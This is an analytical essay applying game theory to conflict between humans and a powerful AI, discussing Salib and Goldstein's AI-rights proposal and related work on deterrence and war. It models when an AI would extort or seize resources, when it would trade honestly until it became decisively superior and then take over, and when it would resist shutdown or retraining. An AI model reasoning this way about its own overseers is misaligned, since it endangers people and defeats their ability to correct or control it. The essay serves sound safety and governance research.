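In the game without a takeover, the human floor of 1 is what people get by withholding, so it depends on how well they can live without the AI. It can fall without any hostile act. If people came to rely on AI to grow food and run hospitals, the floor might fall from 1 to 0.2, and the AI could then seize in up to 95 per cent of rounds before humans would do better by withholding.

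Once the AI can take over, the floor is the worst it could do to people who resist as well as they can. It depends on weapons, food supplies, energy and who controls them, not on the AI's intentions. If the AI could kill everyone, the floor is no higher than extinction, and perhaps lower, because an AI able to keep people alive against their will could do worse things to them. The folk theorem then guarantees humans only that no equilibrium is worse for them than this floor.

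Neither being useful to the AI nor being able to retaliate raises the floor. Retaliation makes a takeover less attractive, so it lowers t. In the table, cutting t from 7 to 5 raises the best possible outcome for humans from just under 2 to 4, but the floor stays at −10. Anything that made a takeover less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it succeeded, would raise the floor, such as better defences or limits on what the AI can control. If takeovers failed ten times in eleven, and humans got a payoff of 1 whenever they failed, the floor would be back up to 0.

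If attacking humans would cause the AI large losses, an attack is less likely in many equilibria. But those losses do not by themselves remove the equilibria in which the AI uses the threat of attack to extract whatever it wants. People who feel safe because an attack would hurt the AI may overlook this.

### Which equilibrium the players would reach

*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) stresses that the folk theorem shows which outcomes can be equilibria, but not which will be reached. So humans might do far better than the floor.

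The forum essay *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* gives an extreme example of a bad equilibrium. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. They all want it cooler. In the equilibrium, everyone chooses 99. If anyone goes lower, everyone chooses 100 in the next round before returning to 99. A prisoner who turns the dial to 30 makes the first round about 0.7 degrees cooler and the next one degree hotter, so a patient prisoner leaves it at 99. The minmax temperature is 99.3, which one prisoner can secure by choosing 30 even if the rest choose 100.

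A commenter on a follow-up post, *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, objected that nobody would have a reason to carry out the punishment. The objection holds for the version in that post, where everyone switches to 100 for good. It fails for the original version if the prisoners are patient enough (δ of at least 0.7), because anyone who refuses to punish lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees immediately but causes another round of punishment.

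There are better reasons to doubt that real players would end up there. A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one player changing strategy at a time. If two prisoners kept their dials at 30, the temperature would be at most 98.6 even with everyone else at 100, so both would be better off than at 99. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* likewise argues that the 99-degree equilibrium is not robust. Another commenter simulated learners who occasionally switched to strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every learner was choosing 30 within 10,000 steps. But the learners started from random strategies, so this did not test whether a group already stuck at 99 would escape.

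These results are encouraging about avoiding equilibria that are bad for everybody. The prisoners have identical interests, so any change that helps one helps them all. In the unequal game, both sides have a reason to avoid the breakdown payoffs of 1 and 3. But they have no shared reason to choose steady trade over an arrangement in which the AI seizes half the time, because the AI prefers that arrangement.

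Players may avoid an outcome that would benefit them both if reaching it means trusting each other. Roemheld illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate, a player who cooperates alone gets 0, and a player who doesn't cooperate gets 8 regardless. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk only if the other player is at least 80 per cent likely to cooperate. Humans and AIs face a similar gamble when deciding whether to rely on each other.

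Players may also struggle to find an equilibrium. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three players is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard. This difficulty favours arrangements that are simple enough to find and describe.

A focal point, in Schelling's sense, is an outcome that people converge on because it stands out. When he asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, many chose Grand Central Station. "Trade in every round" stands out in a similar way because it is easy to state and any seizure is plainly a breach, whereas an agreement to seize half the time needs a lottery that both sides can check. An AI trained on human writing might recognise the same focal points as people.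 But "the stronger side takes everything" is also simple and has many historical precedents.

Doubts about the other player can also influence which equilibrium the players reach. Cooperation can survive in a long game with a fixed end if each player thinks the other might return like for like. Fudenberg and Maskin generalise this by showing that, for any individually rational outcome of a two-player game, some small chance that a player is "crazy" in a suitable way makes an equilibrium close to that outcome possible. A small suspicion that an AI would always honour its agreements could help to sustain trade, and a small suspicion that it would take over at the first sign of resistance could help to sustain extortion.

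Bargaining theory gives a more definite prediction. In 1950 Nash proposed that two bargainers should settle on the feasible outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. In the unequal game without a takeover, humans get 1 and the AI gets 3 if bargaining breaks down. Steady trade gives each side a gain of 3, for a product of 9. If the AI seizes half the time, humans gain 1 and the AI gains 4, for a product of 4. Nash's solution is therefore steady trade, which is the best outcome humans can get.

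With a takeover worth 5 to the AI, a breakdown leaves humans with −10. Compared with a breakdown, steady trade now gains humans 14 and the AI 1, for a product of 14. Letting the AI seize in every round gains humans 10 and the AI 3, for a product of 30, and this is Nash's solution. Humans then get a payoff of 0, even though steady trade is still an equilibrium for any δ of at least 2/3. The AI can insist on nearly everything because humans have so much more to lose from a breakdown. If better protection raised the human payoff after a takeover from −10 to 0 while the AI still got 5, Nash's solution would give humans 3.

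## Moves that end the game, and decisive superiority

Punishment in a repeated game works only if the injured player can still respond. In the unequal game between humans and an AI, a takeover lasted only one round, so humans were still there afterwards. A real takeover might leave nobody able to respond, because the AI could kill everyone or gain permanent control of every weapon and power station.

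A game-ending move is an action that removes the other player, or its power to respond, from all later rounds. Trigger strategies can't deter such a move. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, a player who defects gains 7 once and then loses 13 a round, because the partner defects in return. If the first defection also leaves the partner unable to respond, the defector avoids that loss. The partner's threat to retaliate is credible in Selten's sense, because the partner would still want to carry it out, but it no longer has the power to do so.

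One side has decisive superiority if it can defeat the other for good with losses it is willing to accept. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other things, that is large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Decisive superiority also depends on what the winner would lose. A nuclear power that could destroy a small neighbour does not have it if the fallout and the loss of its allies would outweigh the gains. Two AIs with the same weapons may therefore differ in whether they have decisive superiority, because one wants the spoils more or minds the losses less.

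### Attack or ignore

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) build their model of conflict between humans and AGI around a move that ends the game. They believe theirs is the first formal model of such conflict. The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, and each player can attack or ignore the other.

An attack can be nonviolent. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while attacks by an AI include anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein expect either side to attack as hard as it could, because a weaker attack would give the other side time to recover and strike back. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being switched off would soon face a much larger group of people.

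| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

A successful attacker gets the resources the other side would have used, but fighting destroys some of them, and it destroys the most when both sides attack. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each by leaving each other alone.

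Humans have a reason to attack because, under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI spends computing power on its own goals, the company loses money and will want to retrain or replace it. The company keeps the benefit of doing so, while the AI's retaliation could fall on anyone who might take the company's side. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack too.

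Salib and Goldstein consider several ways to avoid conflict between humans and AIs. Humans could threaten AIs with legal penalties for bad behaviour, but an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose. Humans could promise not to switch AIs off arbitrarily, but any gain to AIs from this promise would be an equal loss to humans, so AIs would have good reason to expect humans to break it. The two sides could also sign a contract not to attack each other, but if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it, and perhaps nobody on the losing side would survive to sue.

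### Trade worth 3 a round

Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but not a peace treaty between humans and AIs.

Without a court, a single sale is a prisoner's dilemma too. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, each gets 3. If only one of them keeps the bargain, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if neither keeps it, each gets 1. When a court makes the cheater pay damages, each gets 2 if only one keeps the bargain, so each does better by keeping it whatever the other does. The court alone sustains each trade, even if the players never meet again. Repetition matters in this model only because it makes peace worth more than war.

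In every round of the combined game, the two sides either trade or attack. If both trade, each gets 3 and the game continues. Any attack ends the game. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would keep the peace out of self-interest, as long as the game has no fixed number of rounds. They expect many billions of separate deals, far more than 1,667.

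The appendix works through a shorter game with a fixed end. Trade is worth 4 a round to each player, a lone attack is worth 10, and if both attack, each gets 2. Three rounds of trade give each player 12, more than the 10 from a lone attack, and reasoning backwards from the third round leaves trade as an equilibrium.

This seems to avoid the unraveling that a known last round normally causes, but the result depends on how the model counts payoffs. An attacker's 10 is its total for the whole game, so a player who trades twice and then attacks still ends up with 10. A real AI that attacked its trading partners after years of business would presumably keep what it had earned. If the attacker kept the 8 from two rounds of trade, it would finish with 18 instead of 12. Attacking in the third round would then be best whatever the other side did, since it would add 10 instead of 4 against a trader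 and 2 instead of 0 against an attacker. Trading in the second round would bring 4 and then 2, which is less than the 10 from attacking, so both sides would attack in the second round too, and by the same reasoning in the first. If payoffs are counted this way, only an open-ended game can sustain peace, and whether it does at any point depends on the value of the trade still to come.

### Adding the discount factor

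Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and remark that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds. But it can also mean that no number of rounds is enough. Trade for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). At δ = 0.999 this comes to 3,000, so an attack worth 5,000 is better however long the trade could last. Trade is worth at least as much as an attack only if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5000, that is, δ ≥ 0.9994

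If both sides are perfectly patient, the chance that the relationship ends for some outside reason must be no more than 0.06 per cent a round.

How demanding this is depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is a day, a δ of 0.9994 compounds to about 0.80 over a year, so an AI could care a fifth less about next year than about this year and still keep the peace. If a round is a year, the AI has to be almost perfectly patient. In general, the trade in each round must be worth at least (1 − δ) of what a victory would bring. For an AI with a yearly δ of 0.95, a year's trade with humans would have to be worth 5 per cent of everything it could seize by defeating them, which would be a very large amount if it could seize the whole world economy. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides richer without limit, which would lower the δ required, but that growth would also increase what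 the AI could seize.

### Mutual attack, and equal strength

Salib and Goldstein's final matrix replaces the long series of trades with its total value.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5000 | More than 5000 each |

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium here. If humans expect the AI to attack, they get 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading, and the same is true for the AI. Salib and Goldstein accept this and describe the game as a stag hunt, in which each side trades only if it is fairly sure the other will too.

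How sure a player must be depends on the value of trade, V. If the other side will trade with probability q, trading is worth qV on average and attacking is worth 5000q + 1000(1 − q). Trading is the better choice if

q ≥ 1000 / (V − 4000)

If trade is worth 5,001, just above the threshold, a player should trade only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other side will. At 6,000 it needs to be 50 per cent sure, and at 10,000 only 17 per cent.

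The appendix calls peaceful trade the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but its numbers give a tie. In a game like this, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. At those odds, trading is worth an average of 6 (half of 12), and so is attacking (half of 10 plus half of 2). A fourth round of trade would break the tie in favour of peace.

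Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could make trust easier by granting these rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could take the full value of a weak AI's work, so paying for it would be a costly signal that they meant to cooperate. This could reassure an AI about humans, but would do less to reassure humans about the AI. A weak AI has no good alternative to trading, so its behaviour at that stage is little evidence of what it would do once it had one.

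The payoffs are also symmetric. Each side gains 5000 by attacking alone, loses everything if the other side attacks alone, and earns 3 from a trade. Suppose instead that the AI is strong enough to win any war, whoever attacks first, and gets 5000 while humans get 0. Humans now gain nothing by attacking, so the AI has no reason to attack out of fear, and the reasoning that made the game a stag hunt no longer applies to it. But attacking is also safe for the AI, so it keeps the peace only if trade with humans is worth more to it than 5000. If it earns 1 from each trade instead of 3, its δ must be at least 0.9998.

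### What Salib and Goldstein reply about much stronger AIs

Salib and Goldstein apply their argument only to moderate-power AIs, which fall between low-power AIs that humans can reliably control and high-power AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. This middle category is very wide, and they think AIs will probably stay in it for some time. If the first AIs that humans considered for rights were high-power, they write, humanity would be dead whether or not it granted them rights.

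They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it stopped having reasons to cooperate. Being able to win a war would not be enough, because winning must also be worth more to it than continued trade. In their example, two sides have equal chances of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

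This argument also works when the sides are unequal, though the terms get worse for the weaker one. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 76 per cent of the resources from a war and humans can expect 4. The AI would accept any division that gave it more than 76, so humans could keep up to 24 per cent. If the AI were certain to win, humans could keep at most the share that a war would destroy, which is 20 per cent here. If war destroyed only 1 per cent, they could keep no more than 1. Salib and Goldstein point out that for war to destroy so little, an AI would need weapons that were cheap, deadly to people, harmless to everything else, and too fast for people to destroy their own resources in response.

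They also think that trade with humans could stay worthwhile for an AI that was better than humans at every task, because of comparative advantage. They concede that neither reason would hold for an arbitrarily powerful AI, and that an AI short of a resource humans need to live, such as energy, might find humans more trouble than they were worth.

Their account of the losses from war assumes that the world's resources are divided only once. A war also happens once, but the winner could keep using what it won forever, so an AI can find war worthwhile long before it can win with trivial losses.

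### When patience makes war more attractive

Suppose peace pays an AI s in every round. A war costs it c once. With probability p the AI wins and then gets w in every round for ever, and otherwise it gets nothing. Peace is worth s / (1 − δ), and war is worth pw / (1 − δ) − c. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that war is better when

pw − s > c(1 − δ)

The left side is the average gain per round from having fought, allowing for the chance of losing. The right side is the damage from the war spread over all future rounds, so it is smaller when the AI is more patient.

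Suppose that in the unequal game the AI's payoff is s = 6 from trading and w = 8 from seizing what humans produce, with p = 0.9 and c = 20. The left side is then 7.2 − 6 = 1.2. At δ = 0.9, the right side is 2 and the AI keeps the peace, because peace is worth 60 to it and war 52. At δ = 0.99, the right side is 0.2 and the AI fights, because war is worth 700 and peace 600. The AI's choice switches from peace to war at δ = 0.94.

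| AI's chance of winning (p) | Average gain a round from fighting (pw − s) | The AI fights if δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | None | Never fights |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 |

Patience would make the AI a reliable partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector gains once and then loses in every later round. The same patience gives it a reason to fight the war, because there it loses once and then gains in every later round.

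In Salib and Goldstein's model, patience also favours peace, because an attacker receives 5000 once, while trade pays 3 in every round for ever. But the land, power stations and computers that a victorious AI seized would go on producing. If victory paid w in every round and the war itself cost nothing, trade would be better only if w were less than 3, whatever the value of δ. Salib and Goldstein could reply that trade with humans would create value that an AI couldn't produce alone. The disagreement would then be about whether an AI would earn more per round by trading with humans or by working alone with everything it had taken from them, and greater patience on either side wouldn't resolve it.

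An AI with modest goals might not earn much more alone than in peace. If w were 6.5 instead of 8, a 90 per cent chance of winning would be worth 5.85 a round, less than the 6 from peace, and the AI would never fight. But an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips could use any amount of resources and would care about the distant future.

Humans could also try to avoid war by offering the AI better terms. War is worth pw − c(1 − δ) a round to the AI on average, which is 5.2 at δ = 0.9 and 7 at δ = 0.99. The more patient AI earns 6 from steady trade, so it will attack unless humans offer it more. In the unequal game, humans can get at most 2 a round when the AI must have 7, by letting it seize in half the rounds. Since a takeover would leave them with −10, they would do well to agree. But the AI might use the extra resources to improve its chances in a war. If p rose to 1, war would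 be worth 7.8 a round to the patient AI and humans would be left with at most 0.4, so it could take almost everything without fighting.

### Armed peace

*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) shows in an economic model of conflict over time that a longer shadow of the future may harm cooperation. In the model, conflict wastes more when the players value the future more and when resources can grow faster. This is a problem for the hope that growing trade will keep AIs peaceful, because faster growth can also make winning more valuable.

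Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, asked why two sides would fight when both knew everything relevant, which rules out the usual explanation that someone made a mistake, such as a leader overestimating his army. In their model, both sides would gain in the short run by settling. But a side that does better than its opponent today is also likely to do better tomorrow, so the rewards of winning compound, and settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage.

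Their argument holds only if the two sides cannot make a binding agreement about the future. If they could, they would divide the gains now and avoid the destruction. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, identify the same two conditions behind civil wars: opponents cannot enforce long-term contracts about arms, and open conflict changes their future strength in a way that peace does not. Both conditions would probably hold between humans and a powerful AI, since no court could enforce a promise not to seek decisive superiority.

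In McBride and Skaperdas (2009), *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, each side must keep spending on arms to maintain peace. In a laboratory test of the model, two sides compete over a prize of 100 in every round, and each spends 30 on arms. If they settle, they split the prize, and each has 20 left. If they fight, the war destroys 30 of that round's prize, and each has an even chance of winning the other 70. The loser is out for good, while the winner gets the whole 100 in every later round and no longer needs arms.

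In the first round, a war is worth 35 − 30 = 5 to each side on average. In each later round it is worth 50, half the chance of 100. Settling is better if

20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 50δ / (1 − δ)

and so only if δ is no more than 1/3. Peace therefore lasts only if the war would destroy at least as much now as the two sides would otherwise spend on arms later, with later spending discounted. With a δ of 1/3 or less, the future savings are too small to justify the destruction.

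Above that threshold, no payment from one side to the other can make both prefer peace, because war gives them a higher combined payoff. At δ = 0.5, the two sides together get 80 from peace and 110 from war, counting the whole future.

This model leaves out trade, which is the main reason to expect peace in Salib and Goldstein's model. If trade added 10 a round to each side's income until a war ended it, the threshold would rise from 1/3 to about 0.56. If it added 30, war would never be better, however patient the two sides were. The outcome depends on whether the gains from trade cover the cost of mutual suspicion, which would include what humans spent on monitoring and containing an AI and what the AI spent on evading those measures. Cheaper ways for the two sides to check on each other would therefore make peace more stable, even if neither became more trusting.

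The most extreme assumption is that losing one battle eliminates a side permanently. McBride and Skaperdas report that the result also holds when a side must lose a series of smaller conflicts before it is eliminated. They note that the folk theorem's threats may fail in this setting because an eliminated loser cannot punish the winner. They accept that disarmament equilibria, if they existed, could coexist with the warlike one. They would still expect the players to end up in the warlike one, because its strategies are simpler and don't rely on punishments that the players might later agree to cancel.

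McBride and Skaperdas find possible examples in the two world wars. The First World War went on even after it had become ruinous and trench warfare had shown each side how strong the other was. In the Second World War, they think the Allies wanted to rule out any comeback when the United States did not accept the peace that Japan was seeking. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because leaders might also have fought on because they had promised victory or hated the enemy.

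### Expecting to become superior

If humans and an AI have roughly equal power today but both expect the AI to gain decisive superiority later, that expectation can change how they behave now.

Suppose humans and the AI both know that the AI will gain decisive superiority at the start of round 20 and will from then on treat humans however it likes, whatever they did before. Round 19 then works like a known last round, even though the game continues, because nothing done in it affects how the AI behaves later. Cooperation unravels from there back to the first round.

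If nobody knows the date, cooperation can survive. Let h be the probability in each round that parity ends before the next one. After that, each side gets some payoff that doesn't depend on what happened before, so this payoff adds the same amount to the value of cooperating as to the value of defecting, and it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the calculation for grim trigger, with the chance that parity lasts another round included in the discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, cooperation is an equilibrium if

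δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.35

At δ = 0.95, cooperation can survive with h as high as 0.63. Even if the players expect parity to last only two more rounds on average (h = 0.5), cooperation survives at δ = 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Disagreement about when, or whether, AI will overtake humans may therefore help the two sides cooperate in the meantime. If both players can predict that h will rise over time, cooperation can unravel as Becker and Cudd described, working backward from the point where δ(1 − h) falls permanently below 0.35.

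The AI's reason to keep small agreements also depends on the length of a round, which is roughly the time one side takes to notice a breach and respond. If humans could do that within a day, the AI would have reason to keep such agreements until very close to the end of parity. If humans needed a year, and both sides expected parity to end within months, the AI would have little reason to keep them at all.

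How each side behaved during parity might still matter after it ended. Suppose humans knew that a superior AI would give them an extra 1.75 in every round after parity if they had kept their agreements. With a δ of 0.8, that is worth 7 in the last round of parity, exactly what they would gain by defecting, so they would have no reason to cheat. But once the AI had decisive superiority, humans could not force it to keep this promise, and the promise would not stop the AI from cheating in the last round of parity. The AI would need another reason to keep its word, such as its own goals or the opinion of other powerful agents.

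An AI that expects to become superior may also have a good reason to stay peaceful for now. Take the AI that would fight at δ = 0.99, because war is worth 700 and permanent peace is worth 600. Suppose that in every round there is a 10 per cent chance that, before the next round, the AI becomes strong enough to win for certain at no cost. If it keeps the peace until then and takes over afterwards, the value of waiting, W, is given by

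W = 6 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × W)

where 800 is the value of getting 8 in every round for ever. This gives W ≈ 782, so waiting is better than fighting now. The AI will trade honestly for ten rounds on average and then take over. During those rounds it behaves exactly like an AI that prefers peace for good, so its good record is no evidence about what it will do later. (Humans who suspected this would have a reason to attack while they still could.)

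Salib and Goldstein take seriously a similar risk, that an AI with property rights could buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and might grow from moderate to high power. They estimate that rights would still reduce the overall risk, because war is almost certain without them in their model. To slow the AI's growth, they suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how useful a violation was to an AI seeking that kind of power, even if the violation had not yet caused harm. They also suggest improving human defences, so that AIs would still lose a lot in a war.

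Slowing the AI's growth reduces h, its chance per round of becoming superior, but this does not always make war less likely. In the example with δ = 0.99, the AI waits only if h is above about 1 per cent. If humans held h below that, the AI would attack now, while it had a 90 per cent chance of winning. But at δ = 0.9, where the AI prefers permanent peace to war, slowing its growth would make the peace last longer. Better defences would help in both cases. If they cut the AI's present chance of winning to 75 per cent, it would gain nothing from an immediate war however patient it was, and humans could slow its growth without provoking one.

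## Threats the weaker side could carry out

Humans who could not defeat an AI might still hold it to its agreements if they could make it lose more from a breach than it gained. The threat of retaliation deters a breach only if humans would notice it, work out who committed it, survive with the means to respond, be able to hurt the offender, and prefer doing so to letting the matter drop. Humans can meet all five conditions with an AI that answers one company's emails, but each becomes harder to meet as AI systems become more capable.

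In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to rival governments, proposing that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such threats need clear red lines that the deterring state can monitor, such as a ban on training a model with a certain level of hacking ability, and says it is unclear whether states will manage this. These threats target the people who run a project, who are easier to threaten than the AI itself because they have money, careers and countries to lose.

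### Tracing and surviving a breach

If humans take too long to notice a breach, the punishment may come too late to matter. Once they notice, they still have to find the culprit. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack on the United States, because satellites detect launches and forensic tests help identify the source. They worry that AI could lead to weapons much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that take a long time to appear, and that it could spread disinformation that hides the attacker.

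The penalty needed to deter a breach grows as humans get worse at tracing breaches to the right system. If an AI would gain 5 from a breach and humans trace half of all breaches correctly, the penalty must exceed 10. If they trace one in twenty, it must exceed 100. Punishing innocent systems also raises the required penalty, because a penalty deters an AI only if a breach makes punishment more likely. If humans punish a guilty AI half the time and an innocent one 30 per cent of the time, a breach adds only 20 percentage points to the risk of punishment, and the penalty must exceed 25 to deter the same AI.

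Humans also need something left to retaliate with. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines so that enough of them will survive a surprise attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build AGI, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the fixed cost of trying. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

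V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With D = 100 and I = 1, a strike that has a 10 per cent chance of working is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 910. At 90 per cent the prize must exceed about 12, and at 99 per cent about 2. If an AI became better at disarming humans, smaller and smaller prizes would justify an attack, even if the humans' weapons remained as destructive as before. The paper concludes that the loser of a race to AGI has no second strike, because a state with an AGI that served its interests would dominate its rivals in every domain.

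Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. Submarines hide in a vast ocean, and physics limits how far away their engine noise can be usefully detected. The weapons are simple and have no network connection, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be more vulnerable. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different means of retaliation so that no single breakthrough could disable them all, and accept that this could start an arms race. Speed is also a problem, since construction of the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century.

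### When punishing costs more than the harm

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models the decision to punish. An AI wants zinc for making paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI can buy it or steal it. If it steals, humans can accept the harm, H, or pay a cost, C, to take the zinc back and punish the AI. The AI does best from a theft that humans let pass, less well from trade, and worst from a theft that humans punish. Humans punish only if

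C < H

If humans would be better off punishing theft than tolerating it, the AI foresees the punishment and buys the zinc instead of stealing it. Otherwise, the AI steals the zinc and humans do nothing. Even a punishment that would ruin the AI might not deter it, because the AI also considers how much carrying out the punishment would harm humans.

C rises with an AI's capability for two reasons. Humans give a more capable AI more important work, so stopping it causes more disruption, and a more capable AI can put up more resistance. The figures below are invented.

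| What the AI does | What punishing it involves | Cost of punishing (C) | Do humans punish a theft that costs them 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers one company's emails | Going back to older software | 1 | Yes |
| Schedules a country's freight | Weeks of late deliveries | 8 | Yes |
| Runs power grids and hospitals | Blackouts and deaths | 60 | No |
| Has weapons of its own | A war | 500 | No |

C is also the most that an AI can take without being punished. The AI that runs the hospitals could do harm worth 59 and humans would not punish it, even if it were no more hostile than the AI that answers emails. Thompson accepts that leaving some harm unpunished may be the best humans can do, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

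The most extreme threats would do enormous harm to the side that carried them out. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), an article on a RAND Corporation analysis, describes drastic responses to an AI that humans have lost control of, including building a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy it and shutting down parts of the internet. Humans would have reason to take such steps only if the rogue AI threatened something worse.

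Thompson's model covers a single theft, but humans are more willing to punish when thefts would be repeated. If the AI would otherwise take 10 in every round and humans have a discount factor of 0.9, their total discounted loss is 100. It is then worth losing 60 on a punishment that stops the thefts, but not 500. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) suggests that a small nation such as Finland may even fight a losing war against a larger one to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, though such a reputation is useful only if the nation survives the war.

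Thompson abandons punishment as a way to restrain an AI far stronger than any government, because such an AI could evade or undo it. That leaves only protections that require no punishment, such as humans' ability to stop producing what the AI wants.

### What an AI has to lose

A court can take a person's money, freedom or life. An AI may have thousands of copies and no fixed body, so deleting the copy that broke the rules may do it almost no harm. Thompson mentions fines, limits on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and loss of a deposit the AI had put up as security. Each of these is a penalty only if it makes the AI's goals harder to reach.

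If 1,000 copies of an AI share one goal and do equal amounts of work towards it, deleting one that misbehaves sets the goal back by 0.1 per cent, while halving the computing power of every copy sets it back by about half. Punishing a thousand people for one person's crime would be unjust and might not deter the criminal, but copies with a shared goal all mind a loss to that goal, whichever copy suffers it. If each copy cares only about finishing its own task, it has no reason to mind what happens to the others, or what humans do after the task ends. Humans would therefore need to know what an AI wanted before they could choose a penalty, and at present they can't reliably tell.

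If humans hold a deposit from the AI, they can punish a breach without having to reach the AI. To deter a breach worth 5 that humans trace half the time, the deposit must be worth more than 10 to the AI. It stops working once the AI is strong enough to take it back.

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work at all on a powerful AI outside human control. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, they think sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might stop working. They also think it probably wouldn't weigh the consequences of its actions in the way deterrence requires. Thompson thinks any agent with a goal will look for the most efficient way to reach it, and will therefore respond to credible penalties. This seems more plausible, since an AI able to plan a takeover could presumably work out what it would lose if the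 takeover failed. The more serious difficulty for deterrence is that humans might have nothing left to take from the AI.

An AI that humans can still switch off may also have nothing to lose, if it expects its owner to replace it whatever it does, as Salib and Goldstein argue. How much this matters depends on the odds. Say that continuing to run is worth 100 to an AI. If it behaves, humans keep it running with probability k. If it breaks the rules, humans stop it with probability q, and otherwise it keeps the whole 100. Behaving is at least as good if

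100k ≥ 100(1 − q), that is, k ≥ 1 − q

An AI that expects humans to replace it nine times in ten even if it behaves well has a k of 0.1, so humans need at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping a defection to deter it. If humans kept well-behaved AIs nine times in ten, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. Humans can therefore strengthen a threat by treating well-behaved AIs better, without making the punishment harsher.

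Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that humans might grant AIs physical territory, so that each side would have similar targets, such as cities, that the other could spare in a war. Humans could also threaten this territory, since an AI couldn't copy it. But it could make the AI stronger.

### Why the weaker side may strike early

A side that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight while it still can. Fearon explains this as a commitment problem between states, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war.

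Suppose humans and an AI have 100 to divide every year. A war would permanently reduce this to 80 a year, all of which would go to the winner. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on.

War now is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year to humans on average, and 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the AI. Both would do better if they agreed that humans would get 60 every year and the AI 40. But from next year a war would be worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 to the AI, so it would no longer settle for 40, and humans could keep at most 36. Even if the AI let them have the whole 100 this year, waiting would be worth an average of only

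100(1 − δ) + 36δ

a year. At δ = 0.95 this comes to 39.2, which is less than 56, so humans attack now. They would wait only if their δ were below about 0.69.

Both sides know the odds, understand what the other wants, and would prefer the 60–40 split, but the AI cannot commit to keeping that split once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

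Powell shows that a patient declining side is sure to prefer war if

(shift in the chance of winning) × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

If war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, the expected shift in power has to be more than 25 percentage points to give the side losing power a reason to attack early. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. If it would destroy 1 per cent, a shift of just over one point is enough. Salib and Goldstein count switching an AI off or retraining it as an attack, and doing that to a weak AI destroys very little. Humans who expect an AI to grow more powerful therefore have a reason to act against it early, and the AI has a reason to expect this.

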